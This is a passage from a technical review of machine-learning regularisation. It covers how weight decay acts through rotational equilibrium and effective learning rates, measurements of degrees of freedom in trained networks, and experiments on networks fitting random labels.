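The two effects balance when r⁴ ≈ α²G²/(2κ). At that length, each step turns w by an angle of

αG/r² ≈ √(2κ)

The gradient size has cancelled, so layers with very different gradients all turn at the same rate. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, named this state and derived versions of it for several optimisers. If ω is the decay coefficient, then κ = αω (for an L2 penalty, ω = 2λ). With α = 0.1 and ω = 0.0005, w turns by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, per step. (The effective rate that van Laarhoven printed is proportional to √(α/ω), but the paper's own formulas give √(αω).)

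Kosson and colleagues measured the rotation in ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and found that the scale-invariant layers settled at the predicted rate. They then removed weight decay and set the average rotation directly. A small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with AdamW reached 92.2% accuracy with decay, 91.1% without it and 92.4% with controlled rotation. A small vision transformer trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet reached 72.1% with decay, 69.3% without it and 71.3% with controlled rotation, which rose to 72.5% after light tuning. Controlling the rotation was therefore enough to get the benefit of weight decay.

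Balanced rotation may also explain why AdamW outperforms Adam with an L2 penalty. With the penalty, the equilibrium rotation depends on the size of the gradients, and Kosson and colleagues found that it varied about thirtyfold between layers. Making the layers rotate at equal rates roughly closed the accuracy gap.

For plain gradient descent on scale-invariant weights, a learning-rate schedule can replace weight decay exactly. The schedule starts at α/(1 − κ) and multiplies the learning rate by 1/(1 − κ)² after every step. The weight norm then grows steadily, but at each step the weights point in the same direction as they would with decay, so the network computes the same function. *Position* (2025) proves a more general version and uses it to test complexity measures. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights can grow without limit under this change while the test error stays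 the same, so the weight norm is useless as a measure of fitted complexity in these layers.

### Three mechanisms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested the step-size explanation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Besides SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam, they used K-FAC, which divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature of the loss. These are some of their test accuracies for a 32-layer ResNet:

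| Setting | Optimiser | No decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no normalisation or augmentation | SGD | 85.47% | 86.63% |
| | Adam | 84.43% | 87.54% |
| | K-FAC | 85.24% | 90.64% |
| CIFAR-100, batch normalisation and augmentation | SGD | 73.61% | 77.73% |
| | Adam | 73.60% | 77.40% |
| | K-FAC | 73.70% | 78.02% |

The first mechanism, a higher effective learning rate, applies to SGD and Adam in networks with batch normalisation. Without decay, the growing weights reduce the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 in the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). When Zhang and colleagues applied decay to only the last layer or only the normalised layers, nearly all the benefit came from the normalised layers, where the penalty cannot constrain the function the network computes. They also trained a network without decay but rescaled its layers after every epoch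 to match the weight norms of a network with decay. This removed almost all of the gap in test accuracy between the two networks, and adding decay to the last layer removed the rest.

The second mechanism does restrict the function. It applies to K-FAC in networks without batch normalisation. For a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Zhang and colleagues proved that decay with K-FAC amounts to penalising the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Gaussian input noise leads to the same penalty. In non-linear networks the link is only approximate, but they measured a large fall in the squared derivatives:

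| Optimiser | VGG16, no decay | VGG16, decay | ResNet32, no decay | ResNet32, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 564 | 142 | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| K-FAC | 498 | 51 | 2,115 | 64 |

Networks with smaller derivatives also tended to have a smaller gap between training and test loss. Unlike the weight norm, these derivatives depend only on the function the network computes, so weight decay produced a simpler function here by at least one measure.

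The third mechanism applies to K-FAC with batch normalisation. The curvature estimate shrinks as 1/r², where r is the norm of the weights, and this cancels the effect of weight size on the step. But K-FAC also adds a constant to the curvature to keep the division stable. If the weights grow, this constant dominates and K-FAC behaves more like ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small, which improves the optimiser without penalising complex functions.

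### Removing the decay partway through

In ridge regression, only the final value of λ matters. If the penalty is removed and training continues to the minimum, the model returns to ordinary least squares. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained ResNet-18 and a simpler convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using weight decay for only part of that time.

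Stopping the decay after about 100 epochs did no measurable harm. ResNet-18 still reached a test error of around 5%, the same as with decay throughout. Starting the decay 50 epochs late raised the error to 7%, even though the final stage of training minimised the same penalised loss. In a third experiment they used decay for only 50 epochs:

| Epochs with decay | Gain in test accuracy over no decay |
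|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points |
| 25–75 | 1.39 points |
| 50–100 | 0.24 points |

The early window gave the best accuracy but left the network with larger final weights than the later windows did. Weight decay would not produce this pattern if it worked by shaping the final minimum.

Golatkar and colleagues agree that a higher effective learning rate helps, but only early in training. The average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the last 100. They saw similar timing effects without batch normalisation, so scale invariance cannot be the whole explanation.

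When Golatkar and colleagues removed weight decay at different times during training, the training loss always fell to essentially zero. If the networks would also fit slightly different labels, they all have nearly as many degrees of freedom as training examples, with or without early decay. In that case, the improvement from early decay must come from the function's values between the training points.

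### Noise as an indirect regulariser

Weight decay may still reduce complexity indirectly, because the step size and gradient noise affect which of many possible solutions training finds. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, using ResNet-18 trained by SGD without momentum. They compared runs that began with different learning rates and later switched to the same small one. Runs with the same decay coefficient ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. Only runs that began with a large learning rate reached the lowest test errors.

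Their explanation concerns the noise from training on small random batches. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further just by making its outputs larger. The loss then approaches zero, and so does the noise. Weight decay limits this growth. Combined with a large learning rate, it keeps the loss above zero and the noise alive. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average network then minimises approximately

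penalised loss + ασ²‖J‖²

where σ is the scale of the noise and J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Stronger noise would therefore favour networks whose outputs are less sensitive to their weights.

To test this, they varied the learning rate and the decay coefficient on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and averaged the weights along each run. Combinations with the same product αω had similar test errors and similar values of ‖J‖. Test error was lowest at a product of about 0.005, while ‖J‖ fell steadily as the product rose. On CIFAR-10, ‖J‖ also fell steadily, but test error fell and then rose, so lower sensitivity did not always come with lower test error.

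The evidence for the conjecture is incomplete. When D'Angelo and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging the weights, the ordering of ‖J‖ reversed. They suggest that changing the learning rate and decay may also have changed the solution that training was approaching. Moreover, ‖J‖ depends on both the function and the length of the weights. In a scale-invariant layer, halving the weights doubles the derivatives with respect to them. A lower ‖J‖ is therefore weaker evidence of a simpler function than the lower input derivatives that Zhang and colleagues found.

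The product αω isn't enough to predict accuracy either. Kosson and colleagues held the product fixed for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and accuracy still varied considerably. The learning rate also controls how fast the biases change and affects how long the weights take to reach equilibrium.

### Data augmentation in place of explicit regularisers

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images, such as shifted or mirrored ones. It uses knowledge about the task, since a mirrored cat is still a cat. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, argued that it can replace weight decay and dropout. They trained three convolutional architectures on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, covering eight combinations, and kept the other published settings where available. Light augmentation used only shifts and mirror images, while the heavier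 version also changed scale, rotation, shear, contrast and brightness. These are the average relative gains in accuracy over training with no augmentation, decay or dropout:

| Augmentation | No decay or dropout | Weight decay and dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 3.02% |
| Light | 8.46% | 7.88% |
| Heavier | 8.68% | 7.92% |

The first row leaves out a wide ResNet on ImageNet, whose accuracy fell by 6.22% with weight decay and dropout. Removing both regularisers from the published set-ups, which included light augmentation, improved accuracy in four of the eight cases. With less training data, networks using the regularisers lost more accuracy than those using only augmentation.

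The experiment supports the claim that augmentation did more than the two regularisers combined. It is weaker evidence against weight decay, because Hernández-García and König always removed decay and dropout together. They also kept the learning rates from the original papers, which had used decay. Removing decay lowers the effective learning rate in normalised layers, so a fair comparison would require retuning it.

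Augmentation doesn't generally make weight decay unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and still found that weight decay raised accuracy on augmented CIFAR-100 by about four points. Golatkar and colleagues also used augmentation in all their weight-decay experiments, including the one in which applying decay late raised the error from 5% to 7%.

Hernández-García and König also argue that weight decay and dropout blindly reduce a network's effective capacity, whereas augmentation does not. In normalised layers, however, weight decay cannot reduce capacity directly.

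### Stability

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly accepted the step-size explanation and studied when training becomes unstable. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) again found that stronger decay acted like a higher learning rate in normalised networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A network without normalisation showed no such trend. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the weights had a fixed length. Training converged, wandered chaotically or diverged depending on the effective learning rate.

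Too much decay can cause sudden jumps in the training loss. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) point out in *Weight-norm Criticality* that the curvature of the loss in scale-invariant weights grows as 1/r², where r is the length of the weight vector. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2, so the weights have a minimum safe length. Stronger decay produced more frequent jumps in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and in small normalised networks on MNIST, but not in the same MNIST networks without normalisation. It also led to higher curvature in the normalised networks. Researchers often take low curvature as a sign of a simple solution, but shrinking scale-invariant weights raises curvature even if the function stays the same.

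Training may not settle at the equilibrium between growth and decay. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) derived an exact formula for how the effective step size changes from one step to the next. With a constant learning rate and decay, the formula's equilibrium has almost the same rotation, √(2κ), as the approximation above. But they proved that this equilibrium is unstable in a normalised linear model trained without noise, so training keeps moving around it. This is compatible with Kosson and colleagues' measurements, which were averages over many noisy steps.

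Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, come closest to linking stability with complexity. They trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the whole training set for every step. In a two-layer ReLU network with α = ω = 0.02, the largest curvature settled at about 80 instead of the expected 100. Stronger decay also lowered the largest eigenvalue of the matrix JJᵀ, which describes how a change in the weights moves the outputs together. The researchers conclude that weight decay acts as "a dynamic limit on representational complexity".

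That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. In the linearised formula for degrees of freedom, a direction with eigenvalue d contributes d/(d + ω), provided d and ω are both on the scale of the average loss. With ω = 0.02, lowering d from 100 to 80 leaves the contribution above 0.999. The degrees of freedom depend much more on the many directions with small eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue gives no information about those.

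## Degrees of freedom measured in trained networks

The linearised formula for degrees of freedom requires every eigenvalue of a very large matrix, and it misses part of a network's response to its labels. A more direct method is to change the labels slightly, train again and measure how much the predictions change. Gao and Jojic did this in 2016, in what appears to be the only study to measure degrees of freedom while varying each of weight decay, dropout and input corruption.

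### Degrees of freedom for class labels

Efron's identity in its usual form applies to squared error, but classifiers normally minimise a loss based on log-probabilities. Gao and Jojic used the deviance, which is −2 times the log of the network's probability for the correct class.

The derivation is short with two classes. Let y be the label (0 or 1), μ the true probability of a 1, and f the fitted probability. On average, the deviance on a fresh label exceeds the deviance on the training label by

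2(y − μ) ln(f/(1 − f))

The logarithm is the network's log-odds. If the log-odds respond roughly linearly to the label, with slope D, this gap averages 2μ(1 − μ)D over the possible training labels. By the chain rule, D is (∂f/∂y)/(f(1 − f)). Gao and Jojic replace the unknown μ with f, so the variance terms cancel and leave 2∂f/∂y.

Efron had already derived this two-class result. Gao and Jojic extended it to k classes by writing each label as k − 1 zeros and ones, one for every class except the last. The variance terms become matrices, which cancel in the same way. Adding up over examples i and classes c gives

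df = Σᵢ Σ_c ∂f_ic/∂y_ic

This applies Ye's sensitivity definition to classes. The expected total deviance on fresh labels is the total training deviance plus 2df, as in AIC, but with df in place of the number of parameters. The weak step is replacing μ with f, as with dropout in logistic regression.

A set of 50,000 images in ten classes has 450,000 independent label entries. A network that fit all of them exactly would have 450,000 degrees of freedom.

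### Retraining on perturbed labels

Calculating each derivative separately would take one training run per label entry. Gao and Jojic instead perturbed all the entries at once, with a method that Ramani, Blu and Unser had proposed in 2008 for removing noise from signals:

1. Train the network and record its fitted probabilities.
2. Draw a random number b with mean 0 and variance 1 for every label entry.
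3. Add εb to each entry, with ε = 0.00001, and train again.
4. Multiply the change in each fitted probability by that entry's own b, divide by ε, and add up the results.

The change in one fitted probability combines the effects of all the perturbed labels. Multiplying this change by the entry's own b isolates, on average, the entry's effect on its own prediction. That effect is multiplied by b², which averages 1, while the effects of other entries are multiplied by products of independent random numbers, which average 0.

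Both training runs have to use the same random seed for the initial weights, the dropout masks, the corrupted inputs and the order of the examples. If a different seed changed one predicted probability by 0.01, dividing by ε would turn that change into 1,000. Gao and Jojic also used the same values of b for every setting they compared, to cancel part of the sampling error.

They found that one draw of b was accurate enough, and theory gives some support for this. If the fit were linear, with a symmetric hat matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a single estimate would be at most √(2df), or about 14 for 100 degrees of freedom and 45 for 1,000. A neural network need not respond linearly, so its error could be larger. Using the same b across settings also makes the errors at neighbouring settings similar, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the estimates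 are accurate.

The method also assumes that the fitted probabilities change smoothly with the labels. Gao and Jojic argue that this holds for sigmoid networks trained by gradient descent, because every update is a smooth function of the labels. But a smooth response can still be very steep in places, and the slope over a change of 0.00001 may be a poor guide to what would happen if a label changed from one class to another.

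### Two checks with known answers

Gao and Jojic first checked their estimates on logistic regression, where a model without a penalty, trained to its minimum loss, has exactly as many degrees of freedom as parameters. They generated 100 examples with 20 features and four classes, and fitted five models that used the first 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 features. For each model, the average of five estimates was very close to the parameter count. The gap between training deviance and deviance on 1,000 new examples rose linearly with the estimate, as expected.

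The second check used a network that learns XOR, a function of two binary inputs that is 1 only when they differ. With two hidden units, the network has 9 parameters but an estimated 4 degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic attribute the difference to symmetries that tie the weights together during training.

A simpler explanation is that the four possible input combinations cap the total degrees of freedom at 4, as in Zhou and Landsittel's network with two binary inputs. If m examples share a combination and the network predicts their average label, each label moves its own prediction by 1/m, so together they contribute 1 degree of freedom. Any network flexible enough to fit the four averages therefore has 4 degrees of freedom, which also explains why Gao and Jojic found 4 for every network structure they tried.

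Zhou and Landsittel found a similar limit with four binary inputs, which have 16 combinations. At λ = 0.01, networks with 31 and 61 weights both had about 15 degrees of freedom. The XOR result is therefore a good test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show how training makes weights depend on one another in larger networks.

### Width, depth and model selection

Gao and Jojic then trained deeper sigmoid networks on three data sets. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each had 50,000 training images. The third set had 5,000 examples, each with 30 random inputs and one of four class labels, drawn from the output probabilities of a randomly generated network.

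Wider networks had more degrees of freedom, but only about one for every 100 parameters. The largest CIFAR-10 network, with four hidden layers of 700 units, had about 3.6 million parameters and no more than about 3,000 degrees of freedom. For a given number of parameters, deeper networks had fewer degrees of freedom. All these networks had the same light regularisation, so the experiment doesn't show how much regularisation contributed to the gap between parameters and degrees of freedom.

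Gao and Jojic tested whether the estimates could help choose a network. They added 2df to the training deviance and compared the resulting ranking of networks with the ranking from five-fold cross-validation. They also ranked the networks by ordinary AIC, which adds twice the number of parameters. These are the rank correlations with cross-validation error:

| Data | Using degrees of freedom | Using the parameter count |
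|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.99 | −0.67 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | −0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | −0.78 |

This is strong evidence against counting parameters but weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. On CIFAR-10, the scores that used degrees of freedom ranged from roughly 100,000 to 200,000, while the 2df term was at most about 6,000. The training deviance must have determined most of the ranking, and ranking the networks by deviance alone might have worked almost as well. The test also varied only width and depth, so it doesn't show whether the estimates reflect the effects of dropout, corruption or weight decay.

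### The three sweeps

To study regularisation, Gao and Jojic used networks with three hidden layers and changed one setting at a time, keeping the other two at their base values. They varied the dropout rate δ and the corruption rate q from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the L2 multiplier λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. The base values were δ = 0.1, q = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁵.

| Data | Units per hidden layer | Parameters | Effect of dropout and corruption | Effect of weight decay |
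|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | about 2,900 | Little | Very strong |
| MNIST | 300 | about 419,000 | Some | Very strong |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | about 1.1 million | Much larger than on MNIST | Very strong |

Gao and Jojic conclude that how strongly dropout and input corruption regularise a network may depend on the data. They call the effect of weight decay "highly non-linear", in contrast to its effect in ridge regression.

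The comparison between the settings is uneven, however. Gao and Jojic pre-trained each network as a stack of denoising autoencoders, following Vincent and colleagues, and then fine-tuned it on the labels. According to their description, they applied dropout and corruption only during pre-training, but weight decay in both stages.

Pre-training doesn't use the labels, so dropout and corruption could affect the degrees of freedom only by changing the weights from which fine-tuning started. In logistic regression trained to its minimum, this would have no effect, because the minimum doesn't depend on the starting weights. A deep network can end up at a different solution from a different start, or stop before reaching a minimum, so some effect is possible. In Srivastava and colleagues' networks and in the regression formulas, by contrast, dropout changes the loss that the model minimises on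 the labels. We therefore can't infer from the sweeps whether ordinary dropout has a weaker effect on complexity than weight decay.

The design may also explain the results on synthetic data. Gao and Jojic point out that the inputs were random, so pre-training had no higher-level features to learn. When the inputs to a linear autoencoder are uncorrelated, changing the corruption rate only rescales the output. Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so corruption can change more than the output's scale.

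The ranges tested make the comparison even harder. The strongest weight decay was 1,000 times the weakest, while dropout rates ran from 0 to 0.9. Which range is wider in effect depends on the network and on how the loss is scaled. With different limits, weight decay could have looked much weaker.

### Is the response to weight decay unusual?

For the comparison with ridge regression, Gao and Jojic use the formula 1/(1 + λ), which applies when every eigenvalue is 1. With smaller eigenvalues, the degrees of freedom in ridge regression can also fall sharply over the range of λ that Gao and Jojic used. For an eigenvalue of 0.00003, for example, a direction's contribution falls from 0.97 at λ = 10⁻⁶ to 0.03 at λ = 10⁻³. On a logarithmic λ axis like theirs, ridge regression gives an S-shaped curve with a steep middle.

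The steepness of the fall in degrees of freedom can still distinguish a network from ridge regression. A single ridge term falls from 90% to 10% of its maximum as λ rises by a factor of 81, and adding terms with different eigenvalues can only spread the fall over a wider range. If a network's degrees of freedom fell from 90% to 10% of their maximum over a smaller factor, no ridge regression with fixed features could match it. Gao and Jojic did not make this comparison, so their results don't establish how far the networks depart from ridge regression.

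A steeper fall would be plausible because weight decay on a product of weights can set part of a function to zero at a finite λ. Pre-training is another possible reason, since the penalty also changed the features that fine-tuning started from.

### Flipping labels instead of nudging them

Zhou and Landsittel's 2026 experiments avoid some of these problems because they used no pre-training and flipped labels between 0 and 1 instead of changing them by 0.00001.

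Estimates from flipping one label at a time agreed closely with those from flipping up to 10% of the labels together, though the latter were somewhat less variable. Flipping 20 of 200 labels at a time, with 100 repetitions, requires 1,000 training runs for each data set, whereas Gao and Jojic's method requires two. This many runs is practical for a network with 100 weights but not for a large image classifier.

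They also estimated complexity in two ways that rely on the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed labels. The likelihood-ratio estimate is twice the average improvement in log-likelihood over a model that ignores the inputs. In ordinary regression on random labels, this roughly equals the number of extra parameters. The cross-validation estimate is the log-likelihood on the training examples minus the log-likelihood on held-out examples. Here they are beside the earlier estimates for the network with eight binary inputs and 101 weights, trained on 200 random labels:

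| Estimate | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 124 | 94 | 59 |
| Likelihood ratio | 157 | 125 | 80 |
| Cross-validation | 272 | 134 | 67 |

All three estimates fell as weight decay increased, but the size of the fall depended on the measure. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 roughly halved the first two estimates but cut the third by three quarters. One likely reason is that log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes on held-out examples, which are more common when decay is weak. The cross-validation estimate was also much less precise, with a standard error of 40 at λ = 0.01, compared with 4 for flipped labels.

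Zhou and Landsittel, like Gao and Jojic, found that degrees of freedom depend on the data. They trained a network with ten continuous inputs and ten hidden units on 1,000 examples, using either random labels or labels generated by a network of the same form. At λ = 0.01, the network had about 102 more degrees of freedom with the generated labels than with the random ones. The difference fell to 62 at λ = 0.05 and 42 at λ = 0.1. With two hidden units, the random labels gave slightly more degrees of freedom. A value of λ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of complexity, even for the same network and number of examples.

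### Weight decay or fewer inputs

Zhou and Landsittel's one test on real data used records of 189 births, with a low birth weight as the outcome. There were eight possible predictors, including the mother's age, her weight and whether she smoked. They trained networks on all eight and on the subset that gave the best cross-validated likelihood. The held-out loss is the negative log-likelihood added up over the held-out records, so lower is better. These are the results with ten hidden units:

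| λ | Degrees of freedom, all predictors | Held-out loss, all predictors | Degrees of freedom, best subset | Held-out loss, best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 124.6 | 293.1 | 9.3 | 111.6 |
| 0.05 | 86.7 | 173.1 | 6.8 | 107.8 |
| 0.1 | 61.1 | 138.2 | 5.3 | 108.3 |

A model with no predictors had about 1 degree of freedom and a held-out loss of 117.3. Weight decay halved the degrees of freedom of the network with all eight predictors and greatly improved its predictions, but they were still worse than those of the model with no predictors. Using only two or three predictors helped much more. Stronger decay might have closed the gap, since the loss was still falling at λ = 0.1.

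The degrees of freedom for the best subset are too low to describe the whole procedure, because Zhou and Landsittel chose the predictors first and then measured the network's response with that choice fixed. If they had repeated the selection after every change to the labels, they would sometimes have chosen different predictors, which would have increased the response. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) shows how much this kind of search can matter in linear regression. When best subset selection and the lasso keep the same number of variables on average, the training error of best subset selection is generally far more optimistic. The same problem arises when λ or δ is chosen using the training labels and then held fixed while degrees of freedom are measured.

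### More degrees of freedom than weights

The estimate of 124 for a network with 101 weights is not an isolated case. With eight continuous inputs and 200 random labels, every network that Zhou and Landsittel tested had more degrees of freedom than weights, even with the strongest decay:

| Hidden units | Weights | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 36 | 31 | 27 |
| 5 | 51 | 99 | 84 | 71 |
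| 10 | 101 | 178 | 143 | 116 |

Janson and colleagues explain how this can happen when a procedure picks the fitted values closest to the targets from a set of allowed fits. If the set is convex, meaning that any point between two allowed fits is also allowed, the degrees of freedom cannot exceed the set's dimension. They credit this result to Kaufman and Rosset. If the set isn't convex, the closest fit can jump from one part of it to another, as in Janson and colleagues' example with two observations.

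Kaufman and Rosset give an example in which a model fits a single observation but can output only 1 or −1. The observation has a true mean of 0 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted value is the closer of the two outputs, which is 1 if the observation is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its covariance with the observation is therefore the observation's average absolute value, about 0.08. Dividing by the noise variance of 0.01 gives about 8 degrees of freedom, compared with 1 for a model that can output any value.

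If the noise is a tenth as large, this two-answer model has 80 degrees of freedom, because the jump between the answers stays the same size. If the true mean is 1 instead of 0, the model almost always predicts 1 and has almost no degrees of freedom. Janson and colleagues proved that for any closed, non-convex set of possible predictions, there is some true mean for which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks.

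Degrees of freedom can also exceed the number of variables in ordinary regression. With 50 observations and 15 variables, Janson and colleagues found that choosing the best subset of variables gave more than 15 degrees of freedom for some subset sizes, although using all 15 variables gave exactly 15. They had to generate a few random data sets before finding one with a clear effect.

The functions that a sigmoid network of fixed size can represent do not form a convex set. The average of two functions that a network with two hidden units can represent usually requires four hidden units. Several weights can also change together when a label changes, so the degrees of freedom are not necessarily limited to the number of weights.

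With yes-or-no labels, changing an example's label from 0 to 1 can't raise its fitted probability by more than 1, so each example contributes at most 1 degree of freedom and the total can't exceed the number of examples. The unlimited values in Janson and colleagues' examples therefore can't occur here.

Dividing the estimated 124 degrees of freedom by the 200 examples gives 0.62, the average amount an example's fitted probability moved when its own label changed. Stronger decay reduced this to 0.47 and then 0.30. About 30% of the labels were 1, so their variance was 0.21. By Efron's identity, the expected gap in squared error between training labels and fresh labels therefore fell from 0.26 to 0.20 and then 0.12 as decay increased. These figures have the same meaning even when the degrees of freedom exceed the number of weights.

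Janson and colleagues object to treating degrees of freedom as the size of a model, but not to using them as a measure of optimism. It makes sense to say that weight decay halved the network's response to its labels, but not that a network with 101 parameters behaved as if it had 124.

Jumps could also affect Gao and Jojic's results. If their method were applied to the two-answer model on one data set, the nudge wouldn't change the answer unless the target were within about 0.00001 of zero, and the estimate would be 0 instead of 8. A smooth network can behave in nearly the same way if its response is very steep over a narrow range. Averaging over many data sets would eventually include the steep part, but Gao and Jojic measured each network on one set of labels. Their estimates could therefore be too low wherever replacing a label would move training to a different solution, and they would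 not show the reduction in complexity from a regulariser that prevents such jumps.

### Later measurements

No later study appears to have repeated the dropout sweep with this measure. There is still no test that used dropout while training on the labels, although Gao and Jojic's method would require only one extra training run for each dropout rate. Sigmoid networks with layer-by-layer pre-training are no longer common as image classifiers, so the 2016 results are of limited use for current networks.

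*Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix* studied dropout using the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. It combined these derivatives for many examples into one matrix and found that the matrix's singular values were highly correlated with the complexity of the learned function. The singular values measure how the function varies across the data, not how it would change if the network were trained on different labels.

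*Predicting Generalization with Degrees of Freedom in Neural Networks* proposed a new measure inspired by Ye's generalised degrees of freedom. It focused mainly on double descent. It criticised earlier measures for requiring too much computation, ignoring the regularising effects of the training procedure, or failing to match double descent quantitatively.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found a way to estimate a network's use of its labels without retraining. With squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the predictions by an amount that is approximately linear in the labels. By adding up these steps, they write the final prediction at an input x as

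f(x) ≈ s(x)·y + c(x)

where y contains the n training labels, s(x) contains the weight that the prediction gives to each of them, and c(x) comes from the network's initial predictions. Their effective number of parameters for a set of inputs is n times the average of ‖s(x)‖². This gives p for least squares on p features, measured at the training inputs.

For ridge regression, this measure is the sum of the squares of dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ), which is smaller than the usual degrees of freedom. In the earlier example with four eigenvalues, it is 2.07 instead of 2.49 at λ = 1, and 1.09 instead of 1.51 at λ = 10. It also falls as λ rises, but its values are not interchangeable with Gao and Jojic's.

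The approximation was good when the learning rate was small. When the task was to separate 3s from 5s in MNIST, it was orders of magnitude more accurate than linearising the network once around its initial weights. But s(x) depends on the path training took, which depends on the labels. The measure treats the path as fixed, so it leaves out the part of the response that comes from learning different features or reaching a different solution.

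Its main advantage is that it also works at test inputs, which matters for networks that fit every training label and therefore all have n degrees of freedom on the classical measure. Jeffares and colleagues found that complexity at training and test inputs diverged in both double descent and grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Their double-descent experiment varied the network's width, not its regularisation. Applying the measure to different dropout rates or strengths of weight decay would be a natural extension, though it requires the network's gradients for every training and test example at every training step.

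Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) compared a broader set of regularisers in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. They measured what they call geometric complexity, the average squared derivative of a network's outputs, before the final activation, with respect to its inputs. This is the quantity that small Gaussian input noise penalises in a regression network. It fell as they increased the L2 penalty, and also when they penalised the largest singular value of each layer or the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

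The result supports the view that weight decay makes the fitted function smoother, but some of the fall in geometric complexity could reflect when Dherin and colleagues measured it. They measured each network when its test accuracy was highest. Networks with different penalties may reach that point after different amounts of training, and geometric complexity tends to grow during training.

Geometric complexity can also change differently from degrees of freedom. A network's output can change steeply with its inputs yet hardly depend on any individual training label, as when a large training set clearly establishes a sharp boundary between two classes.

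## Networks that can fit random labels

Large image classifiers can learn labels that have nothing to do with the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks without any other change. Most networks learned the labels almost perfectly, often even with weight decay or dropout. This should not have happened if weight decay and dropout worked by limiting what a network can learn.

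### True and random labels

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. Without regularisation, the networks learned between 99.3% and 100% of the 50,000 random labels. Their test accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Training used the same learning rate as with true labels and took only a small constant factor longer.

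With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still learned the random labels perfectly. AlexNet was the exception, because its training failed to converge. With true labels, every network reached a training accuracy of at least 99.8%, and these were the test accuracies:

| Network | Random cropping | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | No | 85.75% | 86.03% |
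| Small Inception | Yes | 89.31% | 89.05% |
| Small AlexNet | No | 76.07% | 77.36% |
| Small AlexNet | Yes | 79.66% | 81.22% |
| Three hidden layers | No | 52.39% | 53.35% |
| One hidden layer | No | 50.51% | 50.39% |

Weight decay raised test accuracy by at most 1.6 points and lowered it slightly in two cases. Random cropping, a form of data augmentation, added three to four points, and the choice of architecture affected accuracy far more than either.

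Zhang and colleagues also trained Inception v3, a larger network, on the 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | Yes | No | No | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| True | No | No | Yes | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| True | No | No | No | 99.53% | 59.80% |
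| Random | No | Yes | Yes | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | No | No | Yes | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | No | No | No | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Weight decay alone reduced the share of random labels that the network learned by about seven points. Adding dropout raised it again by three. With both settings on, the network still learned about 1.17 million arbitrary labels. (There was no run with augmentation and random labels.)

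Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". The random-label results support the claim that it is not sufficient well, but whether it is necessary depends on what counts as good generalisation. The unregularised network's test accuracy of 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but 18 points below that of the fully regularised network. Augmentation alone accounts for 13 of those points. Dropout and weight decay together added the other five while barely changing training accuracy.

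### Why this counts against shrinking capacity

The traditional explanation is that a regulariser confines training to a small set of functions. Few functions in such a set can match accidental patterns, so a low training error implies a low test error. Rademacher complexity makes this precise. For functions h with outputs of 1 or −1, it is

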